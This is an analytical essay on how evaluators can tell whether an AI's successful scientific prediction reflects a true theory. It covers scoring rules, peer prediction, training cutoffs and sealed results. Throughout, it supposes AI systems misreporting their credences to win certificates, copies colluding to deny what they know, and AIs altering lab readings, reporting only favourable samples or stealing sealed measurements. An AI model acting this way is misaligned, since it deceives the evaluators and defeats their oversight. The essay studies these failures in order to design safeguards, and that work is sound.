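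Even if evaluators multiply all the penalties by a constant, small lies will still add little to an AI's expected penalty. Before any multiplication, an AI with a credence of 0.25 loses only 0.0025 on average by reporting 0.2. Evaluators can allow for this by requiring a report lower than the credence they care about. Suppose a certificate is worth V to the AI, and the evaluators set the largest possible penalty at 100V. An AI with a credence p above 0.1 will report 0.1 only if 100(p − 0.1)² is less than 1, which means p is below 0.2. So if the evaluators certify only reports of 0.1 or less, every AI that gets a certificate has a credence below 0.2.

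The logarithmic rule may work better for very bold predictions. Its penalty is −ln of the probability that the AI gave to whatever happened. An AI that is certain of success expects a Brier penalty of 0.81 if it reports 0.1 and 0.998 if it reports 0.001, so the more extreme lie adds little to the penalty. Under the logarithmic rule, the two penalties are 2.3 and 6.9. But the logarithmic penalty is infinite if something happens that the forecaster called impossible, so experimenters have to cap it, and Schlag and colleagues note that the capped rule is no longer strictly proper.

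### What the AI wants besides the score

These calculations require the evaluators to know V and to know that the AI cares about nothing else its report could affect. They also assume that the AI cares only about its average score, regardless of risk, and that its report doesn't influence the outcome. The last assumption could fail if the AI runs the laboratory, because it could then make its own forecast come true.

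People often have other stakes in the event they are predicting. Suppose a farmer thinks a drought is 50% likely. Money is worth twice as much to him in a drought, when he has little of it, so a penalty hurts him twice as much then. Under the Brier rule he does best by reporting 2/3. Someone who sees this report can't tell him apart from a neighbour who has no crops and thinks the chance of drought is 2/3.

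*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) sets out the general result, which Joseph Kadane obtained with Robert Winkler. It compares scoring rules with two other ways of eliciting probabilities. All three can give a false reading if the forecaster has other stakes in the event, unless the forecaster values every unit of money equally. For example, suppose an AI that values money this way will become famous if the compound superconducts. Its report doesn't affect whether it becomes famous, so the prospect of fame gives it no reason to lie.

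A certificate is a different kind of stake because the AI gets it for the report itself. It distorts the reports of even a forecaster who values every unit equally, as happened with the credence of 0.9.

Economists disagree about how far an experiment's design can correct for stakes that the experimenter doesn't know. Judging by its title, *The impossibility of experimental elicitation of subjective probabilities* (1996) takes the pessimistic side. Karni's *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (1999) presents a design that works for people who, like the farmer, value money differently depending on what happens, provided they obey the axioms of expected utility theory. It isn't clear that this design would help with an AI that wants a certificate.

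Experimenters can also overlook something their subjects care about. In *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2020) tested a standard method that supposedly rewards honesty. It has people compare a bet on their own performance with a random bet. Many people prefer to bet on themselves even when the odds are the same, and the subjects reported beliefs about themselves that were 18% higher than their true ones. An AI could likewise have come to like being thought original, and evaluators who didn't know this would set the penalties too low.

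It is also uncertain whether a score affects an AI's behaviour. Money motivates people because it buys things they want, whereas a score influences a model when developers use it in training to make high-scoring answers more likely. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) study another scoring method in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* and say that its incentive works on models that developers have trained on the score or that reason about how to maximise it. Other models have no reason to respond to a penalty announced in a prompt.

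Training on forecasts has a big advantage over training on human verdicts. Friedl and colleagues proved that a capable AI becomes dishonest if its evaluators make mistakes it can learn to predict. When the reward depends instead on whether a compound superconducts, those mistakes matter much less, because the evaluators only have to read a measurement correctly.

A model can score well in training without having a high score as its goal. One model might learn a habit of stating its real credence. Another might have the goal of making its theories succeed, and state its real credence in training because no certificate is at stake there. The two models' forecasts would be identical until somebody offered a certificate. Multiplying the penalties by 100 wouldn't change the second model's behaviour if its training was over and a high score was never its goal.

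### A credence that no outcome can score

Even an AI that cared only about its score wouldn't necessarily report the baseline credence evaluators need, which is the credence it would have without its theory. Evaluators can score its current credence because the experiment shows whether the compound superconducts. They can't score its baseline credence the same way, because the AI never makes a forecast without its theory.

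If evaluators ask for an AI's baseline credence, meaning the credence it would give the outcome without its theory, and score the answer against the experiment's result, they penalize honesty. Suppose an AI is 90% sure of its theory and has a current credence of 0.902 in the outcome, but would give it only 0.02 without the theory. Truthfully answering "0.02" makes its expected penalty 0.78 higher than answering "0.902" would. An AI trained this way would learn to report its current credence even when evaluators asked for the baseline.

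If evaluators can make a copy of the AI without the theory, they can instead question the copy and score the credence it reports against the experiment's result. Suppose the copy has read the measurement in an obscure thesis and has a credence of 0.97. Reporting 0.04 would then worsen its expected score by about 0.86.

The copy also has less reason than the original to look for the answer. An honest forecaster with a credence of 0.05 expects a Brier penalty of 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. A perfect simulation of the compound could reduce the copy's expected penalty by no more than that, so the copy may not run one. The original could have gained much more from the same simulation, because it could use the result to make an astonishing prediction. The copy might therefore honestly report 0.05 even if the original had worked out the answer. Evaluators can reduce this problem by raising the penalties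 until the simulation is worth the copy's effort.

A copy that has the same motives as the original is harder to deal with. If the original wants its theory accepted, a copy may guess that somebody has proposed a theory and want that theory accepted too. The certificate then has some value for the copy, and the evaluators again have to know how much.

The evaluators could also pay copies to find another route to the result. Suppose they offer a prize to any copy that can name the temperature at which the compound superconducts and support the answer with a source or a derivation from accepted physics. They keep the announced temperature from the copies, so that none can invent a derivation to fit it. The prize rewards a copy for proving that it has an answer, which is much easier than proving that it has none. Say the evaluators start with a 10% probability that a copy has access to the result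 if the theory is false. If a copy with access would claim the prize nine times out of ten, an unclaimed prize lowers that probability to about 1%. However, copies that cared more about the certificate than the prize would leave the prize unclaimed, which would falsely reassure the evaluators.

### Experts who know nothing

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which an employer can't check what an expert knows. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) ask in *Falsifiability* whether the employer could use Popper's requirement that a theory be refutable. In their example, Alice will draw a ball from an urn that may contain balls of n colours. Bob offers to tell her what the urn contains, but he may never have looked inside. No draw could refute a claim that every colour is possible, so Alice requires Bob to rule out at least one colour. She gives him a reward u, and he pays a penalty d if she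 draws a colour he ruled out.

If Bob has looked inside, he rules out the rarest colour. It makes up at most 1/n of the balls, so his expected payoff is at least u − d/n. With ten colours, a reward u of 1 and a penalty d of 8, this is 0.2, so he accepts the contract.

If Bob hasn't looked in the urn, any colour he picks might be the most common one. Olszewski and Sandroni assume that an ignorant Bob always considers the worst case, which here is a net loss of 7. But he can choose the colour at random. Alice then catches him with probability 1/n whatever is in the urn, so his expected payoff is also 0.2 and he accepts. An ignorant Bob would accept any contract of this kind that an informed Bob would always accept.

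More data wouldn't help Alice. Suppose she is going to toss a coin forever. Bob writes down a random sequence of ten results and says that the first ten tosses won't match it. He does the same with a random sequence of 11 for the next 11 tosses, one of 12 for the next 12, and so on. His theory rules something out at every stage, but the chance that it ever fails is at most 1/1,024 + 1/2,048 + 1/4,096 + ... = 1/512, however the coin behaves. Even a penalty 500 times the reward wouldn't deter him. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that an ignorant expert has such a method for any reward and any penalty.

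These theories are falsifiable but not risky in Popper's sense, because someone who had never heard of them would also expect the forbidden sequences not to turn up. Evaluators who calculated likelihood ratios would give them little credit. If the ten colours are equally common, correctly ruling one out multiplies the odds on Bob's theory by only about 1.1.

Olszewski and Sandroni also consider contracts more generally, including *verification contracts*, in which any payment that depends on the data goes to Bob as a reward when the data fit his theory. If the payments meet a mathematical condition, an ignorant Bob accepts every verification contract that an informed Bob would accept. Even if he could learn the true probabilities very cheaply, he would do better to invent a theory at random.

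In a *refutation contract*, any payment that depends on the data goes from Bob to Alice, and some of these contracts deter an ignorant Bob. Suppose Alice observes one swan a day. From Bob's theory she works out a number m such that, according to the theory, there is at most a 1% chance that the first non-white swan will appear after m or more white ones. She pays Bob 0.02 in advance and fines him 1 if this happens. If he knows the true probabilities, he expects to gain at least 0.01. If he invents theories at random, there is some large number that m will almost certainly not exceed. If the first non-white swan appeared after more white swans than that, he would almost certainly pay the fine, so a Bob who considers only the worst case refuses. But he pays the fine only if the swans happen to appear in that order, as Olszewski and Sandroni admit, and a less pessimistic charlatan might accept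 the contract.

Whitmeyer and Zhang (2025), in *Redeeming Falsifiability?*, reply that the simpler contract can work if real experts can learn more and charlatans can't. In one of their examples there are two possible outcomes, one of which has a probability of either 1/3 or 2/3, and nobody knows which. Bob gets 280 for predicting that one outcome won't happen, and pays a fine of 600 if it does. A charlatan can do no better than toss a coin, and expects 280 − 300, a loss of 20. An expert who thinks the two probabilities are equally likely would expect the same loss without learning more, but can pay 20 for an experiment that identifies the right probability three times out of four. That lowers the chance of a fine from 1/2 to 5/12, so the expert expects 280 − 250 − 20, a gain of 10.

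All these contracts are meant to keep out people who falsely claim to know something, whereas a certificate of risk has to keep out an AI that hides what it knows. This is harder because an informed Bob can do anything an ignorant Bob can, including choosing a colour at random. A cautious ignorant Bob will accept a contract only if some strategy guarantees that he won't expect a loss, whatever the urn contains. An informed Bob can use the same strategy, so no contract that depends only on what Bob says and what Alice draws can attract the cautious ignorant Bob and put off the informed one.

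If an AI without the relevant knowledge would act on its credence, evaluators can offer a bet that an AI with that knowledge would not want to take. An AI that knows a compound will superconduct doesn't want to bet that it won't, and the Brier score discourages it from reporting a low credence for the same reason. But an AI that is confident only because it believes its theory would also turn down the bet, and evaluators want to certify that AI's prediction as risky.

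### What a decision to predict reveals

Evaluators might learn something from the AI's decision to make a prediction. *The Positive Economics of Methodology* (Kahn, Landsburg and Stockman, 1996) models researchers who can construct a theory before or after seeing the evidence, and discusses what rewards would lead them to choose well. In related work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, Kahn, Landsburg and Stockman argue that a successful prediction is evidence that a scientist is talented, and therefore more likely to endorse a good theory. Scientists may also know their own talent better than anyone else does, which may affect whether they attempt a prediction.

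Suppose a scientist gains 1 point for a correct prediction, loses 0.5 for a failed one, and gains 0.1 for explaining the result afterwards instead. A talented scientist who is right 60% of the time expects to gain 0.4 points by predicting. A mediocre one who is right 5% of the time expects to lose about 0.43. Only the talented scientist will predict, so colleagues can recognise the talent before anyone does the experiment.

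*Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing* (Chen 2025) illustrates how requiring predictions first can filter out bad theories. In its simulation, researchers choose among 100 ideas. A good theory identifies the best two, while a bad theory gives no way to distinguish among the 100. Most ideas with results strong enough to publish come from good theories if researchers must choose before seeing the data, but from bad theories if they can look first, because a researcher with a bad theory then searches all 100 ideas for the largest result. Chen still thinks looking first is usually better, since data also help researchers find good ideas. That argument matters less to evaluators who want to know whether one particular theory is true.

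Prior access makes the decision to predict much less informative. On the same scale of rewards, an AI that has read the measurement and has a credence of 0.97 expects about 0.96 from predicting, so it has more reason to predict than the talented scientist. Heavier penalties make this problem worse. If the penalty for a failed prediction were 20 points, only forecasters more than about 96% sure would predict. The talented scientist would stay silent, and most of the remaining predictions might come from AIs that already knew the answer.

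### Scoring AIs against one another

*Peer prediction* is a way of rewarding honest answers without knowing the right ones. Because it doesn't depend on the outcome of an experiment, evaluators could in principle use it for questions about baseline credence.

In the version that Qiu and colleagues use, several models answer the same question. Another model, which can be much weaker, estimates how likely one participant was to give the answer it gave. It then sees a second participant's answer and makes a new estimate. The second participant's score is

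ln(new probability) − ln(old probability).

An answer that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5 scores 0.92, and one that lowers it from 0.2 to 0.1 scores −0.69. The procedure repeats this for every pair of participants. The idea is that people who know the truth can help others predict what honest people will say, and can often guess where the less informed will go wrong.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models start with the same probabilities, each does best by answering honestly as long as the others do. No other stable pattern of behaviour gives any of them a higher expected score. They also prove an approximate version of this result for large enough groups of models that start with different probabilities.

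To test this, they took 37,079 questions from 85 subjects. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using 120,000 pairs of answers. The scores came from a 135-million-parameter model, about 60 times smaller than the one being trained. This second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly.

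Direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of the judge, but peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the size of the scoring model. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak scoring model relies more on the participants' answers because it can't work out the answer itself, so a misleading answer does more damage to the participant that gave it.

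When an honest and a deceptive version of the same model competed, the honest one scored higher on 80% of questions in one pairing of models and on only 44% in another. Average scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80) and physics (0.75), but negatively with accuracy in general knowledge (−0.56). The negative correlation is a concern for evaluators because an AI may have prior access simply by remembering a fact.

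The theorems cover a participant that lies alone, but not a group that lies together. In one experiment with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter scoring model, the deceptive participants scored higher than the honest ones whenever at least two were deceptive. With a much smaller scoring model, the honest participants scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

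Copies of one AI are especially likely to lie together. Suppose several copies have read the thesis about the superconductor, and each has to say whether the compound is "likely" or "unlikely" to superconduct. Most compounds don't, so the scoring model starts by giving "unlikely" a probability of 0.95. If it sees one copy answer "likely", it gives a probability of 0.9 that another will say the same. The rules of probability then fix the remaining scores:

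| This copy's answer | The other copy's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Likely | 2.89 |
| Likely | Unlikely | −2.25 |
| Unlikely | Likely | −2.25 |
| Unlikely | Unlikely | 0.05 |

The copies score best if they all tell the truth. But once the others say "unlikely", a copy that tells the truth does worse than one that goes along. If a certificate is worth more than about 2.8 points to each copy, they are all better off denying what they know. Asking about baseline credence doesn't solve this, because the copies can still agree on a false figure. They could even settle on the estimate they expect the evaluators to make, without arranging it beforehand.

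AI systems from different developers are less likely to share an interest in the certificate, but they may not share the knowledge either. If only the AI under test has read the thesis, its honest answer doesn't help predict the others' answers, so it gains nothing by telling the truth. Evaluators would need systems with the same information but different motives, and to choose them they would first have to find out what information each one had.

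## Limiting what the AI could have known

Evaluators who can't find out what an AI knew may be able to limit what it could have known. If the AI can't have seen the result, they don't have to rely on it to admit that it had. For the superconductor, they could train an AI only on text from before anyone measured the compound. They could ask a laboratory to measure the compound and keep the result sealed until the AI has made its prediction. Or they could record the prediction before anyone makes the compound.

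Most of the evidence concerns training cutoffs, which save time because evaluators can test a model today on discoveries that scientists settled long ago.

### Models that stop at a date

Several groups have trained "vintage" language models, which learn only from old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. They call such models contamination-free by construction, but report that talkie had learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. An earlier version had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal.

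*Leakage* happens when information about an outcome reaches a model that was not supposed to have it. This can happen because some modern documents carry the wrong date and some old books contain later introductions and footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered the text with a program that looked for anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. The newest software for transcribing scanned pages makes fewer mistakes than older software but tends to insert modern facts. Modern influence also entered when Levine and colleagues taught talkie to hold a conversation, because they used Claude models to grade its answers and chat with it.

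Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to avoid that last problem. They trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of text dated 1700 to 1913. When they then trained it to follow instructions, they allowed only answers made of words from an old source passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

To test for leakage, they collected 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. They first measured the probability each model gave to the words describing each event. For the vintage models, this probability began to fall around the cutoff and stayed lower for later events. For a modern model, Llama 3.1 8B, it stayed roughly flat. They then questioned the vintage models on 1,744 of the events. An answer passed the relaxed standard if it added something correct to the description, and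 the strict standard if it also gave the right year.

| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled, strict (relaxed) | Later events recalled, strict (relaxed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 34.5% (53.3%) | 0.0% (0.9%) |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% (20.3%) | 0.1% (0.6%) |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% (13.5%) | 0.0% (0.2%) |

TypewriterLM recalled only 0.6% of the later events, but it also recalled only 20.3% of the earlier events it was supposed to know. As Luo and colleagues point out, a model has to be able to recall earlier events before its failure to recall later ones is good evidence that it never saw them. If TypewriterLM recalls a leaked event as easily as an earlier one, a rough estimate is that 3% of the later events had leaked (0.6% divided by 20.3%). The true figure would be lower if some of the answers were good guesses from the wording of the question, as they may have been,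 but higher if the training text mentions leaked events less often than ordinary ones, as it probably does. A 3% chance that the model had access to an event is not negligible when the prediction had a 5% chance of coming true by luck.

Luo and colleagues traced two of the leaks, one about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and one about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to publications issued in many volumes over the years. The library records sometimes gave the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s could pass as text from before 1913. This mistake is worrying for anyone testing scientific predictions, because scientific journals are also published in volumes over many years.

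### Checking a cutoff without asking the model

*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) had a harder task, because the open collections of old Chinese books don't record when each book was written. Liu's first attempt dated each book by the first dynasty mentioned in its opening lines, so it assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of 502 to 557. Liu then gave the model trained using these dates the names of the emperors' reigns in order, up to the one current in 1840. The model's most likely next character was the first character in the name of the following reign, which began in 1851.

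Liu rebuilt the collection, using a modern AI model to judge from each book's title and opening characters whether it was written before 1840. The new model has 983 million parameters and was trained on 12,262 books. Prompting such a model can't reveal its cutoff, so Liu tested it on a history of the Qing dynasty, compiled between 1914 and 1927, that describes events year by year from 1645 to 1911. Liu divided the model's surprise at each passage by a modern model's surprise at the same passage. This ratio was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. For four other modern models, the ratio differed by 1% or less between the two periods.

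To test whether missing sources caused the rise, Liu trained smaller models with and without later court records and books. Adding them lengthened the training text by only 2.7% but cut the rise from 33% to 16%. The two models began to differ in the 1820s, when the added records begin. The original model's ratio rises slowly from the 1770s and faster from the 1820s, because the court chronicles that supply most of its Qing material end in 1820. Its real boundary is therefore nearer 1820 than 1840.

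But Liu also searched the new collection for signs of later writing that the cleaning rules had not checked for. The search found at least four books that are probably too late, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. The tests on the model revealed none of this, because they measure how well the training text covers a period on average, and a few stray books hardly change the average. An evaluator worried that the model saw a single measurement in an obscure thesis needs to know about even one such book.

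Far more text is available from recent science than from the nineteenth century, but information from after the cutoff can also leak in less obvious ways. Gebhart and Funk (2026), in *SciTBERT*, trained a separate model for every year from 2013 to 2025 on scientific papers, patents and educational web pages. They note that even the *tokenizer*, the program that divides text into tokens, can leak. If it learned from later text, it may give a compact token to a technical term that only became common after the cutoff, which hints that the term will matter. They therefore trained a new tokenizer for each year. They also used only the citations that existed at the time, since later citations reveal which papers turned out to be related. However, these models have just 149 million parameters, and they turn documents into lists of numbers for comparison rather than proposing theories.

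### Could a model from 1911 discover relativity?

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a demanding test that would train a language model with a cutoff of 1911 and see whether it can arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article that draws on a report in the journal *Nature*, describes how he presented the idea at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

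The independent researcher Michael Hla tried something similar with Machina Mirabilis, a model trained on text written before 1900. Hla described to it observations that had puzzled physicists, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once replied that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. Most of its answers failed, and according to Hla it was usually imitating the language of old texts without understanding how the phenomena were connected.

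The results of such tests depend on where the cutoff falls. mhla, in *GPT-1905*, describes a model that knows Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron but has never heard of special relativity. If it produced special relativity, we would have to ask how much of the work Lorentz had already done. The year 1911 raises the same question, because in that year Einstein published a calculation that the sun should bend starlight by about half the amount that astronomers measured in 1919. A model that had read it would have had prior access to the bending, though not to the right figure. (A model that had read only English might have missed it, since Einstein wrote in German.)

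Success would also be evidence about the AI rather than about relativity, which physicists have already tested thoroughly. If a model with clean training data rediscovered several great theories, evaluators would have reason to give its next theory a higher initial credence.

Zahavy's *LLMs can't jump* (January 2026) argues that a language model could deduce the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but is "structurally incapable" of the leap needed to form them, and that there was too little data in 1915 to find them by looking for patterns. That May, an AI disproved a roughly 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, quoted by 张, called this a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions, though it also combined ideas already in the literature. Zahavy's claim that models are "structurally incapable"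 of such leaps now looks too strong, at least for mathematics.

In Mullainathan's own experiment, his group trained a model on invented planetary systems, all of which obeyed Newton's laws. Leakage was impossible because the training data contained only orbits. The model learned something about the orbits, but instead of one law of gravitation it produced a different law for each system, and each law had its own errors. A perfect cutoff can rule out that a model looked up a result, but it doesn't show that the model reached the result through a true theory.

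### Results that the AI has had no chance to read

Vintage models are much too weak to stand in for the AIs whose theories people will want to test. On a set of hard school science questions, where guessing scores about 25%, TypewriterLM scored 27.9% and talkie 35.6%. A modern model with only 4 billion parameters scored 51.6%. Levine and colleagues also trained a model on modern web text, using the same design and amount of computing as talkie, and it did better than talkie even after they removed questions that made no sense in 1930. They expect to collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, which they estimate is enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. It will be hard to go much further because the supply of text from before 1931 is fixed.

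A model can't have learned in training about anything that happened after its training cutoff, so evaluators can test even the strongest models on newer results. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, did this with six models, the newest of them GPT-5.4, and 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026.

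To screen for leakage, they searched several databases for the earliest date on which each paper appeared, since researchers often post a paper online months before a journal publishes it. They also removed newly coined names and acronyms from the questions, because a new name can reveal that a method succeeded. When models wrote their own proposals, an AI judge searched the web for anything in them that was unknown at the cutoff, and gave no credit if it found something.

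No model got more than 53% right on whether a particular advance would happen by a certain date, although always answering "no" would have scored 57%. All six also tended to predict that advances would come later than they did. But the models did hardly better on advances from before their cutoffs. For these earlier advances, GPT-5.4's accuracy was only about one percentage point higher on the yes-or-no questions, and about four points higher on questions about which method had worked. Its training data probably covered many of these advances, so either it hadn't retained the results or it didn't connect them with the questions.

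Search access made a bigger difference. When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to date advances made after its cutoff, letting it search older web pages raised its score by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and letting it search the whole web added a further 0.44. For a model like this one, evaluators should probably worry more about what it can look up while it works than about exactly when its training data ends.

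Researchers can make sure the AI doesn't already know the answer by asking about results that don't exist yet. Wu and colleagues have started collecting such questions in what they call a time capsule. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI agents use a computer, was 79.6%, and they asked the models when it would reach 83%. It reached 83% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted.

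A sealed result is quicker to check, because someone has already done the experiment. The co-scientist's prediction was roughly a test of this kind, since the Imperial College team had kept its finding secret. A laboratory could also publish a scrambled version of the result beforehand, which nobody could unscramble but anyone could later use to confirm that the laboratory hadn't changed its answer. But the result still has to be stored somewhere, and the AI might gain access to it. If the laboratory's staff use the same AI to analyse their data or draft their paper, they may give it the result.

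### Questions that give part of the answer away

Even if nobody leaks the result, the evaluators' question may reveal part of it. Wu and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 chose the right method from four options 79% of the time, but when it had to propose its own method, its answers averaged 5 out of 10. The two scales aren't comparable, but the list of options evidently helped a great deal, because the model's own proposals were fairly workable but matched the real approaches only weakly, at 3.3 out of 10.

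Suppose the superconductor's critical temperature could be any of a thousand values. Someone who knows nothing has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing the right one, but a one-in-four chance if the evaluators offer four options. Picking the right temperature from that list can therefore multiply the odds that the theory is true by at most four, however surprising the temperature was. A credence of 0.10 in the theory would rise to at most 0.31.

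Open questions can contain hints too. One of Wu and colleagues' examples concerns drugs that act on the same receptor as morphine. Researchers discovered that some of these drugs make the receptor release a molecule called GTP more readily than bind it, and that these drugs can strengthen pain relief without worsening certain side effects. The open question was how to separate pain relief from side effects, "given the bidirectional nature of GDP-GTP exchange". Somebody who had never thought about that exchange would learn from the question that it mattered. Another question was in which month researchers would develop such a method, which implies that they would succeed.

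Experiments with vintage models have the same weakness. Levine and colleagues found that talkie could write a few short programs in Python, a language invented about sixty years after its cutoff, if they first showed it examples. In one case the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the function that decodes it, which only required changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Hla gave Machina Mirabilis a much larger hint by including a thought experiment that Einstein had to come up with himself, in which a passenger in a lift can't tell gravity from acceleration. Even choosing the photoelectric effect from everything that physicists didn't understand in 1900 takes hindsight.

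Evaluators can avoid most of this by letting the AI choose its own subject and state its prediction unprompted. But then it may choose a subject where it already knows the result. A compromise is to have people who don't know the result write the questions.

### Working out what nobody revealed

A seal can stop an AI from reading a result, but not from deriving it without the theory it says it used, for example by simulating the compound. Suppose that, if the theory is false, there are independent 5% chances that the AI has read the result, that it has derived it in some other way, and that it predicts it by luck. A successful prediction then raises the evaluators' credence in the theory from 0.10 to 0.44. With a perfect seal, which removes only the chance of reading, their credence rises to 0.53. If they could also rule out derivation by other means, it would rise to 0.69.

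Wu and colleagues provide some evidence that scientific results can be predicted from published work. They gave people and GPT-4o the same published material about 100 advances in AI research, and asked the people to skip any they recognised. On the yes-or-no questions, the people were right 73% of the time and GPT-4o 52.5%. The material evidently contained clues that the people used and GPT-4o missed. A stronger AI might find clues that people miss, in which case evaluators would wrongly conclude that the answer couldn't be worked out from the material.

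Evaluators could try to give the AI too little time to simulate the answer. Suppose there are 10,000 candidate compounds, and the fastest simulation the evaluators know of takes ten hours per compound on the AI's hardware. The AI records its theory, the evaluators pick one compound at random, and the AI has a minute to give the temperature. It can't simulate the compound in a minute, and simulating all of them beforehand would have taken more than 11 years. But this assumes that the AI has no faster method than the evaluators know of. If it has found one that is 10,000 times faster, it could have simulated all the compounds in ten hours. To limit what a system can infer, evaluators need to know the best way to reach the answer, and they can't expect to know it when the system reasons better than they do.

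The draw is more useful if the theory is explicit enough for the evaluators to apply without the AI's help. Once the AI has recorded the theory, the evaluators draw 20 compounds, calculate what the theory implies for each and then make them. The AI can't pick the cases that suit it, and a theory with few adjustable parts can't encode a secret list of 10,000 temperatures. If all 20 predictions are right, the theory is very probably accurate for most of the 10,000 compounds, whatever the AI knew. The AI could still have fitted the theory to a large number of simulations, so the explanation could be wrong even though the formula works. The islanders in Jamaica could have protected themselves similarly by asking Columbus for a sign of their own choosing.

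### Predictions that the AI can make come true

Columbus could not influence the eclipse he predicted, but an AI that runs experiments, writes software or advises people may have a lot of influence over what it predicts. If it controls the laboratory, it could alter the readings. It could also prepare a compound in 40 slightly different ways and report only the one sample that seemed to superconduct, which would be less obviously dishonest. An AI that predicts a benchmark score may be helping to build the next system to take the test. If an AI predicts that a field will adopt a method, researchers may try the method because of the forecast.

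An AI's ability to influence the result weakens the evidence from a successful prediction in the same way as prior access to the result. A 5% chance that the AI could bring about the predicted result even if the theory were false weakens that evidence exactly as much as a 5% chance that it knew the result beforehand.

Sealed and future results carry different risks, which complicates the choice between them. An AI may be able to steal a measurement that somebody has already recorded. If the measurement hasn't been made yet, the AI has until the day of the experiment to influence it, and a longer wait gives it more opportunity. Evaluators can reduce this second risk by hiding the prediction as well. The AI writes down its figure, someone locks it away, and experimenters who have never seen it make the compound in a laboratory the AI can't reach. The experimenters then can't be swayed by the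 forecast, and the AI has no way to adjust their instruments. This works well for a compound but is much harder to arrange for predictions about the economy or about AI research itself.

### Whom the evaluators still have to trust

All these arrangements depend on trust. Evaluators have to trust the dates in library catalogues, the logs of what the AI read and looked up, and the people who seal the results, draw the lots and run the experiments. Those people may have an interest in the outcome, especially if they work for the company that built the AI.

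Their statements are easier to check than the AI's because they concern files, dates and locked rooms. Luo and colleagues could trace TypewriterLM's knowledge of the Civil Rights Act to a misdated publication, and anyone who looks up Liang Qichao can see that his works don't belong in the sixth century. No catalogue can confirm or refute an AI's statement that it was unsure. Evaluators can also choose custodians who gain nothing if the theory succeeds, and divide a sealed result among several of them so that no one can reveal it alone. They can test the seal by storing a false figure with the real ones. If the AI's predictions match the false figure, the seal has failed, but an AI that suspected the trick could avoid matching it.

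This advantage shrinks when AI systems do the checking. Liu used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to decide which books were old enough. Luo and colleagues used a Gemini model to choose the events for their recall test and to grade the answers. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write their questions, Grok-3 to check them and a smaller version of GPT-5.4 to look for leaked information in the answers, including GPT-5.4's. There is no sign that any of these systems cheated, and people could hardly sort millions of documents by hand. But if an AI helps to decide what goes into its successor's training data, or judges whether its own answers contain leaked information, the evaluators again have to trust that AI. They can use an unrelated system instead and have people check a random sample of its decisions. A sample of a few hundred would show whether the system often makes mistakes, but would probably miss a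 single misfiled thesis.
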